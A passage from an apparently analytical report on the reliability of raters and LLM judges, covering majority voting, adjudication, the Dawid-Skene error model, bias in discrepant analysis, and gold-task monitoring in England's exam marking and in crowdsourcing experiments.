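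These calculations assume that all defects are equally hard to see. Suppose raters spot half of them with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1, so the average is still 0.4. The misses then cluster on the same items, with a correlation of 0.375. The share of defects that nobody flags rises from 22% to 38%, and adjudication catches 58% instead of 71%, even if the adjudicator still recognises 90% of both kinds. Majority voting improves slightly, from catching 35% to 41%. Correlated misses hurt adjudication more than voting because adjudication depends on at least one rater seeing the problem.

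In Kohli's data, the nine LLM judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with the 0.02% that Kohli calculated for independent judges. On the 681 items with some disagreement, the majority was right 63% of the time. Perfect adjudication of every disputed item would have raised accuracy from 72% to 97%, but it would have required reviewing more than two thirds of the dataset. The 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong label would have stayed wrong.

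### False alarms and the most severe score

Raters also raise false alarms. Suppose the raters and the expert adjudicator each flag 5% of safe answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 50 of them dangerous, when each rater catches 40% of the dangerous answers and the adjudicator catches 90%.

| Method | Dangerous answers caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950 safe answers) | Expert readings |
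|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three raters | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Expert adjudicates split items | 36 | 7 | 171 |
| Most severe of three scores | 39 | 135 | 0 |
| Expert scores everything alone | 45 | 48 | 1,000 |

Adjudication catches 18 more dangerous answers than the vote and requires 171 expert readings, or between nine and ten per additional catch. About 135 of these readings go to safe answers that one or two raters flagged by mistake. If the expert also read the answers that nobody flagged, each further catch would take about 85 readings.

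Adjudication should also be compared with using the expert alone, as in the bottom row. Three raters plus adjudication require 3,000 ordinary readings and 171 expert ones. The expert alone is cheaper if an expert reading costs less than about 3.6 ordinary ones, and catches more dangers but raises more false alarms. This comparison depends on the assumed 90%, so measured detection rates of specialists, such as those from medical image reading, matter a great deal.

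Keeping the most severe score means accepting any single flag. With $n$ raters, this rule catches a defect with probability $1-(1-p)^n$ and raises a false alarm with probability $1-(1-f)^n$, where $p$ is one rater's chance of catching the defect and $f$ is one rater's false-alarm rate. For $p = 0.4$ and $f = 0.05$, these probabilities are 78% and 14% with three raters, and 99% and 40% with ten. An adjudicator who sees only the items flagged by the three raters can therefore catch at most 78% of defects.

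The rule makes most sense when flags are nearly always right but raters can easily miss items they should flag. For example, *Rapid screening for Chlamydia trachomatis infection by detecting α-mannosidase activity* counted a patient as infected if either of two established tests was positive. One was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a sample. Culture rarely gives a false positive but may miss an infection.

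### Weighting raters without gold tasks

All the methods so far treat the original raters as interchangeable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any correct scores, and these estimates can then serve as weights. The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table whose entry $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the score $l$ to an item whose true score is $k$. The computation usually starts from the share of votes for each score and alternates between two steps.

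1. Use the current error rates to work out how probable each true score is for each item. If $p_k$ is the share of items with true score $k$, then
$$P(\text{true score of item } i = k) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,x_{ij}}$$
2. Use these probabilities to count each rater's errors again and update the shares $p_k$. An item that is 70% likely to be unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe item and 0.3 of a safe one.

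The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the final estimates are that one answer in ten is unsafe, raters A and B each spot 40% of unsafe answers and raise false alarms on 5% of safe ones, and rater C spots 90% with 2% false alarms. Suppose also that A and B call an answer safe and C calls it unsafe. The product for "unsafe" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.032, and for "safe" it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.016. The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 67%, although two of the three raters called it safe.

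Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalyzed the original 1979 data, in which anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. For 40 patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 1. One of the other five had a 60% probability of being in category 2 and a 40% probability of being in category 1. An evaluator could use these probabilities, which a vote doesn't provide, to decide which items to adjudicate.

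The probabilities can be too extreme, however. Pullin and colleagues note that the original estimation method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, and they recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates. The method also needs many ratings from each person, because on a five-point scale it must estimate 20 separate error probabilities per rater. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) calls this vulnerability to sparse data the method's main drawback. One remedy it describes is to group similar raters and use each group's pooled data to stabilize the individual estimates.

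Dawid and Skene's method has a large advantage over majority voting in favourable conditions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial, who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three ratings per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88% of the true labels and majority voting 79%. The advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points in a separate simulation that had no adversarial raters and in which errors didn't depend on the true label.

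Simulated raters like these make their errors independently, as the method assumes. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that under this assumption, one rater's answer carries no information about another's once the true label is fixed. Step 1 relies on this when it multiplies the probabilities.

Dawid and Skene's model can mislabel answers when raters share errors. Suppose raters A, B and C check 1,000 answers for dangers. All three flag the 50 answers that contain a glaring danger. Another 100 contain a wrong dose, which A and B always overlook and C always looks up and flags. The remaining 850 are safe, and nobody flags them. The model can reproduce these ratings exactly if A and B never make a mistake and C raises a false alarm on 100 of 950 safe answers. The true explanation, that A and B each miss 100 of 150 dangers, fits worse because the model assumes that raters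 err independently. Independent misses at that rate would make A and B disagree on about 67 answers, but they never disagree. Because the wrong explanation fits better, the model underestimates C's accuracy and labels all 100 wrong doses safe. A larger sample with the same pattern would make the wrong explanation look more certain.

Kohli found no large gain from the method on real LLM judges with correlated errors. On the main dataset, the method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On the other three, it gained at most 0.8 points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy against the reference labels, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have for every item, gained at most 0.2 points.

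Human ratings can be ambiguous in the same way. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. All five found no decay in 1,880 cases, and in 789 others only the fifth dentist reported decay. According to the fitted model, the first four are very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, and the fifth is the reverse. But some of the 789 could be decay that the first four tend to miss together. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns about models of this type because different ones can fit the same data equally well but give very different accuracy estimates. Choosing between them requires outside information, which gold tasks can supply. Jin and colleagues describe a version of Dawid and Skene's method that uses their known answers to improve its estimates. In the dose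 example, a few gold tasks with wrong doses would show that C was right.

### The bias from reviewing only disagreements

Evaluators often use adjudicated labels to measure an LLM judge's accuracy. If they adjudicate only the items where the judge and a human label differ, the accuracy estimate is biased, and better adjudicators don't remove the bias.

Suppose the human label and the judge are each right on 90% of items, and both are wrong on 5%. With two possible labels, all items fall into four groups:

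| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 85% | 5% |
| **Human wrong** | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the human and the judge disagree on 10% of items. A perfect reviewer checks only these, sides with the judge on half, and corrects the human label on that half. The judge now matches the final label on the 85% of items where both were right, the 5% where the reviewer sided with it, and the 5% where both gave the same wrong label, which the reviewer never saw. It appears to be 95% accurate, although its true accuracy is 90%. The accuracy of the original human labels is overstated by the same five points. Flipping a coin for each disagreement would also give 95% on average, because the judge would win half of them.

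Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis. They used it in the 1990s to evaluate new DNA-based tests for chlamydia, because the established method, cell culture, missed some infections. When a new test was positive and the culture negative, they ran a further test to see which was right, then recalculated the new test's accuracy. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that this inflates both sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative), even if a perfect test settles the disagreements.

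The FDA guidance works through an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%, but both are wrong on seven of them. A perfect test then settles the nine disagreements, eight in favour of the new test. The new test now agrees with the "corrected" results for 219 of 220 patients, or 99.5%, but its true accuracy is 96.4%. Sensitivity is inflated more, from 86% to 98%, because six of the seven shared mistakes are patients with the condition whom both tests missed. The guidance points out that this revision can never lower apparent agreement, because it can only change disagreements to agreements.

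Laboratories have continued to use the method. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reports that, for one of two bacteria, retesting the disagreements raised sensitivity from 91% to 100% and specificity from 96% to 100%. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* cites limited budget and time as the reason for using the method. Agreement between two of three tests decided each disputed result, and the new test was one of the three, so its own result helped decide whether it was correct. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is more careful. The researchers retested 86 disagreements, and the third test agreed with the new system in 55 of them, but they changed no results because the third test was fallible and they had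 applied it only to disagreements.

Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that relying on culture alone can be worse, because every infection that culture misses and the new test finds then counts against the new test. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* compared the biases of the two methods under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. It found that discrepant analysis distorted specificity only slightly, and generally less than culture alone did, although its estimate of sensitivity was less robust. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected this defense, citing a published example in which both estimates were substantially too high. Hadgu also objected on principle that researchers must never use a new test's results to help decide the true status of the patients on whom they evaluate it.

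Let $J$ be the share of items on which only the judge is right and $W$ the share on which both the judge and the human label are wrong. Comparing the judge with the unreviewed human labels gives an overall accuracy that is off by $W - J$. After a perfect review of the disagreements, it is off by $W$. The defenders are therefore right about overall accuracy when $J$ is more than twice $W$, because the review then reduces the size of the bias. Suppose human labels are right on only 80% of items, an LLM judge is right on 93%, and both are wrong on 2%. The judge's measured accuracy is 77% before the review and 95% after it, which is much closer to the true 93%. In the first example, $J$ and $W$ were both 5%, so the unreviewed comparison happened to give the correct 90%, and the review raised it to 95%.

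So discrepant analysis can be the less bad option when the judge is much better than the human labels. But an evaluator can't tell whether it is, because nobody reviewed any of the items in $W$. Hadgu's principle seems the safer default.

### Reviewing a random sample of agreed items

The remedy is to review some of the agreed items too. The FDA guidance recommends applying a trusted reference standard to all disagreements and to a random sample of agreements. The evaluator then scales up the sample to represent all agreed items. If $N_a$ of $N$ items are agreed, a share $\hat w$ of the sampled ones turn out to be wrong, and the judge wins $D$ of the disagreements, then the estimated accuracy is

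$$\frac{N_a(1-\hat w) + D}{N}$$

If the first example has 1,000 items, the labels agree on 900, of which 50 are wrong, and the judge is right on 50 of the 100 disagreements. A sample of 100 agreed items should contain five or six errors. At the expected error rate of 5.6%, the judge's estimated accuracy is (900 × 0.944 + 50) / 1,000, or 90%, which matches its true accuracy. Pooling the 200 reviewed items would give the wrong answer, because disagreements make up half of the reviewed items but only a tenth of the dataset.

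Estimating the error rate among agreed items precisely takes many reviews. A sample of 100 agreed items gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 280 items, and 1 point takes about 580. Rare shared errors are especially hard to rule out. If 1% of agreed items are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and finding none is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%.

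An evaluator with 200 reviews to spend gets a more precise estimate of the judge's accuracy by reviewing mostly agreed items. Reviewing 40 disagreements and 160 agreed items gives a margin of 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 for 200 items picked at random from the whole dataset and 3.8 for all 100 disagreements plus 100 agreed items. The margin is smaller because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the large agreed group. However, this split corrects only about 29 of the human labels, compared with 56 when the evaluator reviews every disagreement, so the evaluator has to decide whether the reviews are mainly for measuring the judge or correcting the labels.

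The sample also has to go to a reviewer who can see the error the first raters shared. A reviewer who is as likely as they were to overlook a wrong dose will underestimate how many of the agreed items are wrong. Mixing agreed and disputed items and hiding the earlier scores helps keep the reviewer from assuming the agreed ones are right.

### When each method should win

Averaging should work best for graded qualities such as clarity or tone, where competent raters' scores scatter around a sensible value and no single fact settles the matter. With three raters and an error correlation of 0.3, an adjudicator would need a squared error below about half a single rater's to beat the average.

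For defects that are either present or absent, the choice between voting and adjudicating depends mainly on how often a single rater notices the defect. If raters notice it more than half the time, a majority vote of independent raters is inexpensive and becomes more accurate with each pair of raters added. If they notice it less than half the time, voting suppresses the few correct flags, and the evaluator should adjudicate if someone is available who recognises the defect more reliably than the raters do. An adjudicator who can look up the answer will often meet this condition, but one who has only another opinion to offer is less likely to.

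Taking the most severe score suits cases where missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm. In the table of 1,000 answers, this rule catches three or four more dangers than adjudication but raises nearly 130 more false alarms. Ignoring the expert's time, a missed danger would have to be about 36 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the rule. The rule is much easier to justify when no adjudicator is available. Compared with the majority vote, it catches 22 more dangers for the same number of extra false alarms, so a missed danger would have to be only about 6 times as bad.

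Dawid and Skene's method is worth trying when raters differ in ability, each has scored many items, and their errors have different causes. If raters share the same training or blind spot, the method may give the most weight to those who make the same mistake. In that case, gold tasks that test for the suspected error help more than additional ratings.

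## Gold tasks in school examinations

School examinations offer a large-scale test of some of this theory. In summer 2025, the four boards that run England's main school examinations filled around 73,000 examiner contracts and marked more than 17 million scripts, according to the exams regulator, Ofqual (2025). The boards do much of the marking on screen, usually with different raters marking different questions from the same script, and they record every gold task.

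### How exam boards monitor raters

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how exam boards in England use gold tasks, known as seeds. Before marking begins, senior examiners select real answers and agree a "definitive mark" for each, which is also the mark the student receives. The boards then mix these seeds into each rater's work at unannounced times, typically at a rate of about 5%. A rater who gives the definitive mark, or comes close enough, continues marking. Otherwise, the board may offer guidance, retrain the rater or stop them from marking.

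How close a rater's mark must be to the gold mark varies by question. The data form in Ofqual's *Quality of marking* (2021) lets boards enter a tolerance, such as one mark either way, or a list of up to four acceptable marks. The guide also shows that a board can stop a rater from marking one question or from marking altogether, and can then discard all the rater's marks or keep the earlier ones.

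*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes a similar system in the United States, where about 1.7 million students in 11 states and territories took English tests in spring 2017. Raters needed a four-year degree. They studied the rubric and scored examples, practised with feedback, and then took the qualification test discussed earlier. They had two attempts to get 7 of 10 gold tasks right. An attempt also failed if any score was two points off. During live scoring, 5% of the answers were hidden gold tasks, and a second rater independently scored 15% of answers. When these checks raised doubts about a rater, a supervisor reviewed a selection of that rater's scores to find the problem.

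Even when 5% of a rater's tasks are gold tasks, they reveal gradual drift slowly. Suppose a rater's error rate rises from 15% to 25%, and the supervisor steps in if the rater gets at least 22 of 100 gold tasks wrong. This rule catches the drifting rater about four times in five and wrongly flags a rater whose error rate is still 15% about one time in 25. But a rater who has completed 100 gold tasks has also scored about 1,900 real answers. Double scoring gives the supervisor more comparisons over the same period, although the second rater can be wrong too.

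### Where the errors came from

Palermo, who works for the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, analyzed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to 15,087 gold tasks. On average, each rater scored 485 gold tasks, and about 43 raters scored each task. The tasks were short answers scored 0, 1 or 2. The average distance between a rater's score and the experts' score was 0.15 points, equivalent to a one-point error on about one answer in seven.

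A statistical model then divided the variation in error among its possible sources:

| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Rater's team | 0.7% |
| Question | 2.9% |
| Stable differences between raters | 2.9% |
| Answer being scored | 22.1% |
| Unexplained | 71.4% |

Errors depended far more on the answer being scored than on the rater. Many raters misscored some of the same answers, either because those answers were hard to score or because the experts' own score was wrong, and the model can't separate the two. The unexplained variation includes momentary lapses and answers that one particular rater found hard. A large unexplained share is normal for errors of this kind. If every rater had the same one-in-seven chance of a mistake on every answer, all of the variation would be unexplained.

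The 2.9% for raters corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06 points around a model average of 0.16. A rater one standard deviation better than average would be off by about 0.10 points per answer, and a rater one standard deviation worse by about 0.23, more than twice as much.

Even so, dismissing the weakest raters would have removed only a small part of the error. If raters' average errors follow a bell curve and everyone scores equally many answers, dismissing the worst tenth would reduce the average error by about 8%, and dismissing the worst quarter would reduce it by about a sixth. Both figures assume that the supervisor knows exactly who the worst raters are and can replace them with people as good as those who remain.

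This inference applies to raters who had already passed a qualification test and were constantly monitored. Unscreened raters could differ much more, so the inference doesn't show that screening is pointless. The proportions also vary between programmes. Palermo cites a 2017 study by Baird and colleagues of England's A levels, in which individual answers explained at most 2% of the variation and raters' training teams explained 8% to 16%.

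### Which raters did better

Palermo also estimated how much the average error changed with raters' backgrounds and working conditions:

| Comparison | Change in error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Made a two-point error during qualification | +0.020 | 0.013 to 0.028 |
| Evening shift instead of day shift | +0.012 | 0.001 to 0.023 |
| On site instead of remote | +0.008 | −0.002 to 0.019 |
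| Nine or more earlier projects instead of fewer than four | −0.011 | −0.027 to 0.005 |
| Graduate instead of undergraduate degree | +0.004 | −0.003 to 0.012 |
| Current teacher | −0.013 | −0.029 to 0.003 |

Qualification results only weakly predicted later accuracy. Raters who scored ten percentage points higher in qualification had average errors that were less than 0.01 points smaller. This probably understates the test's value, because the data exclude everyone who failed it and because a score on ten or twenty tasks is partly luck. Raters who had once been two points off in qualification, but still passed, made about 12% more error than average in live scoring. An evaluator could therefore learn something from recording the size of a candidate's errors as well as whether the candidate passed.

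Palermo found no clear effect of experience, education or current teaching. The interval for teachers is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the penalty for a two-point error, so a modest advantage remains possible. Evening raters did slightly worse, perhaps because they were tired or because their shorter shifts (3.75 hours instead of 6.5) gave them less practice. That result is uncertain, since adding shift and location to the model didn't improve its fit.

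The raters' accuracy as a group did not rise or fall over time, but individual raters' accuracy fluctuated from day to day. A supervisor who watched only the group average would therefore have missed the raters who were getting worse.

The type of question made a larger difference than any of these characteristics. Errors were 0.044 points larger on questions that tested writing than on those that tested research skills. Raters had a separate rubric for each research question but only general rubrics for writing, which may explain the gap. Writing quality may also be harder to score than the correct use of a source. Palermo recommends putting more hard-to-score answers into training and gold tasks, and sending such answers to the most accurate raters.

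### The chance of getting the definitive grade

In England, Ofqual wanted to know how much marking differences matter for students' grades. The 2016 study by Rhead and colleagues used 11.8 million gold-task marks from the four exam boards. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics* used 16.2 million such marks from summer 2017, plus 198,000 marks from answers that two examiners had marked independently. The update covers GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and AS and A levels, which they usually take at 17 and 18.

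Because different raters mark different questions, few whole scripts had two complete sets of marks to compare. The researchers therefore built up the error on a paper from its questions. For each question $i$, they calculated the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the differences between raters' marks and the definitive mark. If errors on different questions are independent, the error on the whole paper has mean and variance

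$$\mu = \sum_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

They treated this total error as normally distributed and worked out how often it would change a script's grade. Finally, they averaged the result over the marks students had received.

The 2018 update gives thresholds set 0.05 below each subject's mean probability, from which the means follow:

| Subject | Papers | Mean chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
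|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 37 | 86.1% |
| Physics | 45 | 80.5% |
| Biology | 39 | 79.2% |
| Psychology | 15 | 64.0% |
| Geography | 31 | 60.2% |
| English language | 19 | 51.5% |
| English literature | 27 | 51.0% |
| History | 64 | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 11 | 44.6% |

Students are more likely to receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification than for a single paper, because errors on different papers partly cancel out and each grade covers more marks. For whole qualifications, the probability ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature. In every qualification, at least 95% of students could expect the definitive grade or one next to it.

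These percentages depend on exam design as well as marking. Suppose the marking error on a script has a standard deviation of 4 marks, and scripts are spread evenly within each grade. If a grade covers 8 marks, about 61% of students in that grade get the definitive grade. If it covers 16 marks, 80% do, even though the marking is the same. In a real example from the 2016 study, marking errors were twice as widely spread on one GCSE physics qualification as on one A level physics qualification (3.2% of the maximum mark compared with 1.6%), yet the GCSE students had a slightly higher chance of getting the definitive grade (89% compared with 88%).

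High accuracy on each question also doesn't guarantee the right grade. In 2015, physics raters gave the definitive mark on 94.7% of about 2.2 million gold tasks, and were too generous about as often as too harsh. But a physics qualification has many questions, and the chance of receiving the definitive grade still ranged from 85% to 96%.

### Is a different mark a wrong mark?

Dennis Sherwood summed up the 2018 results in the title of his 2019 article for the Higher Education Policy Institute, *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* The figure is an average across subjects. Nearly all the study's data came from gold tasks, and the study used a model to calculate the grade probabilities, but Sherwood's article describes it as blind double marking of a very large number of exams, with each pair of marks converted to grades.

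The regulator, Ofqual, objected to the word "wrong" in its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019). It argued that many answers, particularly essays, have no single right mark, so more than one grade can fairly reflect the same performance. Mary Curnock Cook, a former director of England's curriculum authority, defended this view in *How reliable are exam grades?*, explaining that the definitive mark is a tool for quality control and that several marks on either side of it may be equally legitimate. Rhead and colleagues had made a similar point, adding that the probabilities would be higher if they could count every legitimate mark as correct.

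In *Dear Ofqual…*, Sherwood (2019) asked why the certificate shows only one grade in that case. In a later comment on Curnock Cook's article, Sherwood gave the example of an English script that could legitimately receive 35, 36 or 37 marks. If grade 4 starts at 36, the student gets a 3 or a 4 depending on who marks the script, and a 3 means retaking the exam.

Both sides accept that another competent examiner might have awarded a different grade. Ofqual is right that this doesn't prove anyone made a mistake, but Sherwood's example shows that the student's grade still depends on luck even if both marks are legitimate. The distinction between mistakes and reasonable differences of opinion matters to someone managing raters. Retraining can help a rater who overlooked a fact or misread the rubric, but it can't remove a reasonable difference of opinion, and penalizing one teaches raters to guess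 what the senior examiner thinks.

The gold-task records don't separate these two kinds of difference. Several senior examiners could mark the same gold tasks independently to show how often experts agree. If they agreed no more often than ordinary raters match the definitive mark, the definitive mark would be one expert opinion among several. Rhead and colleagues report that boards keep no formal record of who set each definitive mark, and acknowledge that a definitive mark may be wrong when most raters agree on a different one. Because the 2021 form records tolerances, Ofqual could also report how often marks fall outside them, although a tolerance shows only how much difference a board accepts.

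### Data and policy since 2018

Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published grade probabilities by subject only once, in 2018, although a 2017 board paper said it could produce them routinely. Ofqual publishes the results of challenges to marking every year. In summer 2025, schools challenged 4.6% of grades and the boards changed 1.1%, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). Reviewers left unchanged 62.7% of the GCSE marks they checked and 55.7% of the AS and A level marks.

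The error rate among challenged marks is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest, because schools choose which grades to challenge. The most commonly challenged GCSE grade is a 3, just below the grade 4 that many students need, and almost all grade changes were upward. Nor is an unchallenged mark necessarily correct. Both camps have therefore read too much into figures like these. Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, notes that reviews changed nearly 40% of the marks they covered and asks how many errors remain in the other 97% of marks. Curnock Cook, writing about an earlier year, took the small share of changed grades as a sign that nearly everyone accepted theirs as legitimate. Reviewing a random sample of the unchallenged marks would give an estimate of their error rate, as it would for the agreed items in discrepant analysis.

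Artificial intelligence could eventually let boards check far more than 5% of a rater's work. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* examined the idea in January 2026. In the education magazine Tes, Ofqual called AI promising for quality assurance and rater training but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

### Why the effect of gold tasks remains unknown

We can't tell from these records how much gold tasks improve scoring, because all the monitored raters worked under the same system and no board randomly assigned some of them to work without gold tasks. Palermo suggests that training, qualification and monitoring kept the differences between raters small. That is plausible, but the differences would also be small if the applicants were similar to begin with, or if training reduced the differences and monitoring had no effect.

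Comparing programmes doesn't show how the rate of gold tasks affects raters' accuracy. In England's tests for 11-year-olds, only about one answer in 40 is a gold task, half the usual rate in GCSEs and A levels. Yet Ofqual's *National assessments regulation annual report 2025* (2025) records that raters gave the agreed mark on 99.3% of these gold tasks in 2025. High agreement is much easier to reach in these tests because they cover mathematics, grammar and reading, with no essays.

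The records also leave out some raters who failed gold tasks. Ofqual's 2021 rules exclude data from raters whom a board stopped from marking if their marks never reached students. This makes sense for judging the marks that students received, but it leaves out the cases in which monitoring may have prevented the most harm. Palermo's data probably include some scores from raters who were later dismissed, but don't show how accurate those raters would have been without monitoring.

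The figures depend on which answers the boards choose as gold tasks. Rhead and colleagues warn that a board could easily improve its results by choosing answers that are simple to mark. If a regulator set targets for these figures, boards would have a reason to drop the difficult gold tasks, which are most likely to expose a rater who has misunderstood the rubric.

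## Experiments on gold tasks

Exam boards monitor all their raters in the same way, but experimenters can give different raters different tasks or feedback. The experiments so far are small, and most used paid online workers instead of trained examiners.

### Gold tasks that look like ordinary items

Online surveys often check attention with an explicit instruction, such as "select the first option". Liu, Cai and colleagues compared this kind of check with gold tasks that look like any other item. They recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each of them to pick the safer answer in nine pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the pairs were gold tasks, which looked like the rest for 45 of the raters but had an added line naming the answer to select for the other 45. All raters could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting the gold tasks right.

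The gold tasks were the two items in the dataset on which a reward model was most certain. The model gives the two answers in a pair the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. The difference between them determines the probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first answer, and the certainty $c$ of that prediction:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_2-r_1}}, \qquad c = 2\left|\hat p-\frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Certainty, $c$, is 0 when the model gives both answers equal probability and close to 1 when it gives one answer a probability near 1. If the first answer scores two points higher than the second, $\hat p$ is 0.88 and $c$ is 0.76. The two chosen items were extremely clear, with a second reward model giving the preferred answer a probability above 0.9999 on each.

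The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of gold task | Raters who got both gold tasks right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking tasks separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better. Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest that these tasks may encourage careful work, but the gaps aren't evidence of that, because they only show which raters are careful. Testing whether one kind of check improves the work would mean comparing all 45 raters in one group with all 45 in the other. The first group's average must be between 81.1% and 92.2%, and the second's between 83.3% and 90.3%, so these figures don't settle which group did better. There was also no group without a check.

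Even the advantage in sorting raters is uncertain, because each rater answered only seven ordinary pairs. The difference of 4.1 points between the two gaps would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points even if half of each group had failed the check, which would make the comparison about as precise as it could be.

The explicit checks also had a flaw that may have weakened them. The added line came at the end of the user's question to the chatbot, and in one of the two printed examples it told raters to select the more harmful answer. A careful rater who thought the line was part of the question, and followed the task's instructions to pick the safer answer, would have failed. In the other example, the line named the safer answer, so a rater could pass without noticing it.

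### Gold tasks that teach

Hidden gold tasks let the evaluator assess raters without giving them feedback. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested visible gold tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Raters drew a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs each contained 1 to 14 faces. A visible gold task looked like any other until the rater submitted it. The rater then saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a count of missed faces and a score for each box.

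The score for a face is the area that the rater's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A missed face scores 0. The table gives the average on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No visible gold tasks | 73.7 | 183 |
| Visible gold tasks at the start only | 75.5 | 166 |
| One photograph in five, with a warning for poor work | 75.5 | 168 |
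| One photograph in five, with a bonus for good work | 74.7 | 194 |
| Frequent at first, then one in 20 | 75.7 | 177 |
| Improved version | 79.3 | 168 |

The simple versions added about two points. The improved version added nearly six, mainly on photographs with many faces, where raters without feedback missed the most. It gave raters frequent gold tasks at first and fewer later, and a rater who failed one got another immediately. It also showed raters their running accuracy and pay tier in a banner.

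Raters in the improved version spent slightly less time on each photograph than those without feedback, so working longer doesn't explain their higher accuracy. They may have learned where to look, or concentrated harder. Bonuses and warnings had statistically indistinguishable effects. In separate conditions without gold tasks, accuracy fell to 69.1 when pay depended on the number of faces and to 59.5 when most of the pay came as a bonus afterwards. The researchers suspect that the low advertised price put people off doing the extra work.

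The timing of the feedback mattered more for long jobs than the averages suggest. Raters' accuracy declined over the job if they had gold tasks only at the start or not at all, but held steady if gold tasks continued throughout. This is an argument against relying on a qualification test alone.

Part of the improvement may come from losing weak raters. The improved version blocked people who failed three gold tasks in a row and had a low average, and many raters in the visible gold conditions left after a few photographs. The researchers welcomed these departures, as an evaluator might, but losing those raters makes it hard to tell how much people learned. The improved version also changed several things at once. Only 24 people worked in the condition without gold tasks, and the significance tests compared submissions instead of people, which makes the results look more certain than they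 are. No group had hidden gold tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether visible ones work better.

Judging a chatbot's answer is very different from finding faces, but Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues point out that many rating tasks also involve a search for evidence. A rater who checks a medical answer for a wrong dose has to find it, so feedback that shows exactly what the rater missed could help there too. It would help less with judging tone or clarity, where there is nothing to find.

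Their review of earlier work describes two more experiments on feedback. Gadiraju and colleagues found that training improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40% across four kinds of task, including spotting spam and judging sentiment. Le and colleagues found that the mix of correct answers in the training examples affected later ratings of search results, and that an even mix worked best. For safety ratings, a training set with as many dangerous answers as safe ones teaches raters to recognize dangerous answers but doesn't match the real work, where perhaps one answer in 20 is dangerous.

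Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, used gold tasks as an entire training course. People with little or no experience of rating scored 20 essays and learned the correct score immediately after each one. The session was also their certification test, and the 14 who reached the required accuracy went on to score other essays so that their scores could be compared with those of experienced raters. This comparison can show whether such a short course produces usable raters, but it can't separate the effects of feedback and selection, because everyone got feedback and only those who passed continued.

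Using the same essays to teach and to test also creates a problem with the pass mark. Suppose one trainee gets four of the first ten essays right, learns from the feedback, and then gets all of the last ten right. Another gets seven right in each half. Both score 14 out of 20, but the first is probably the better rater by the end. An evaluator could avoid this by counting only the later essays, but the test would then be shorter and so noisier.

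### When raters recognise gold tasks

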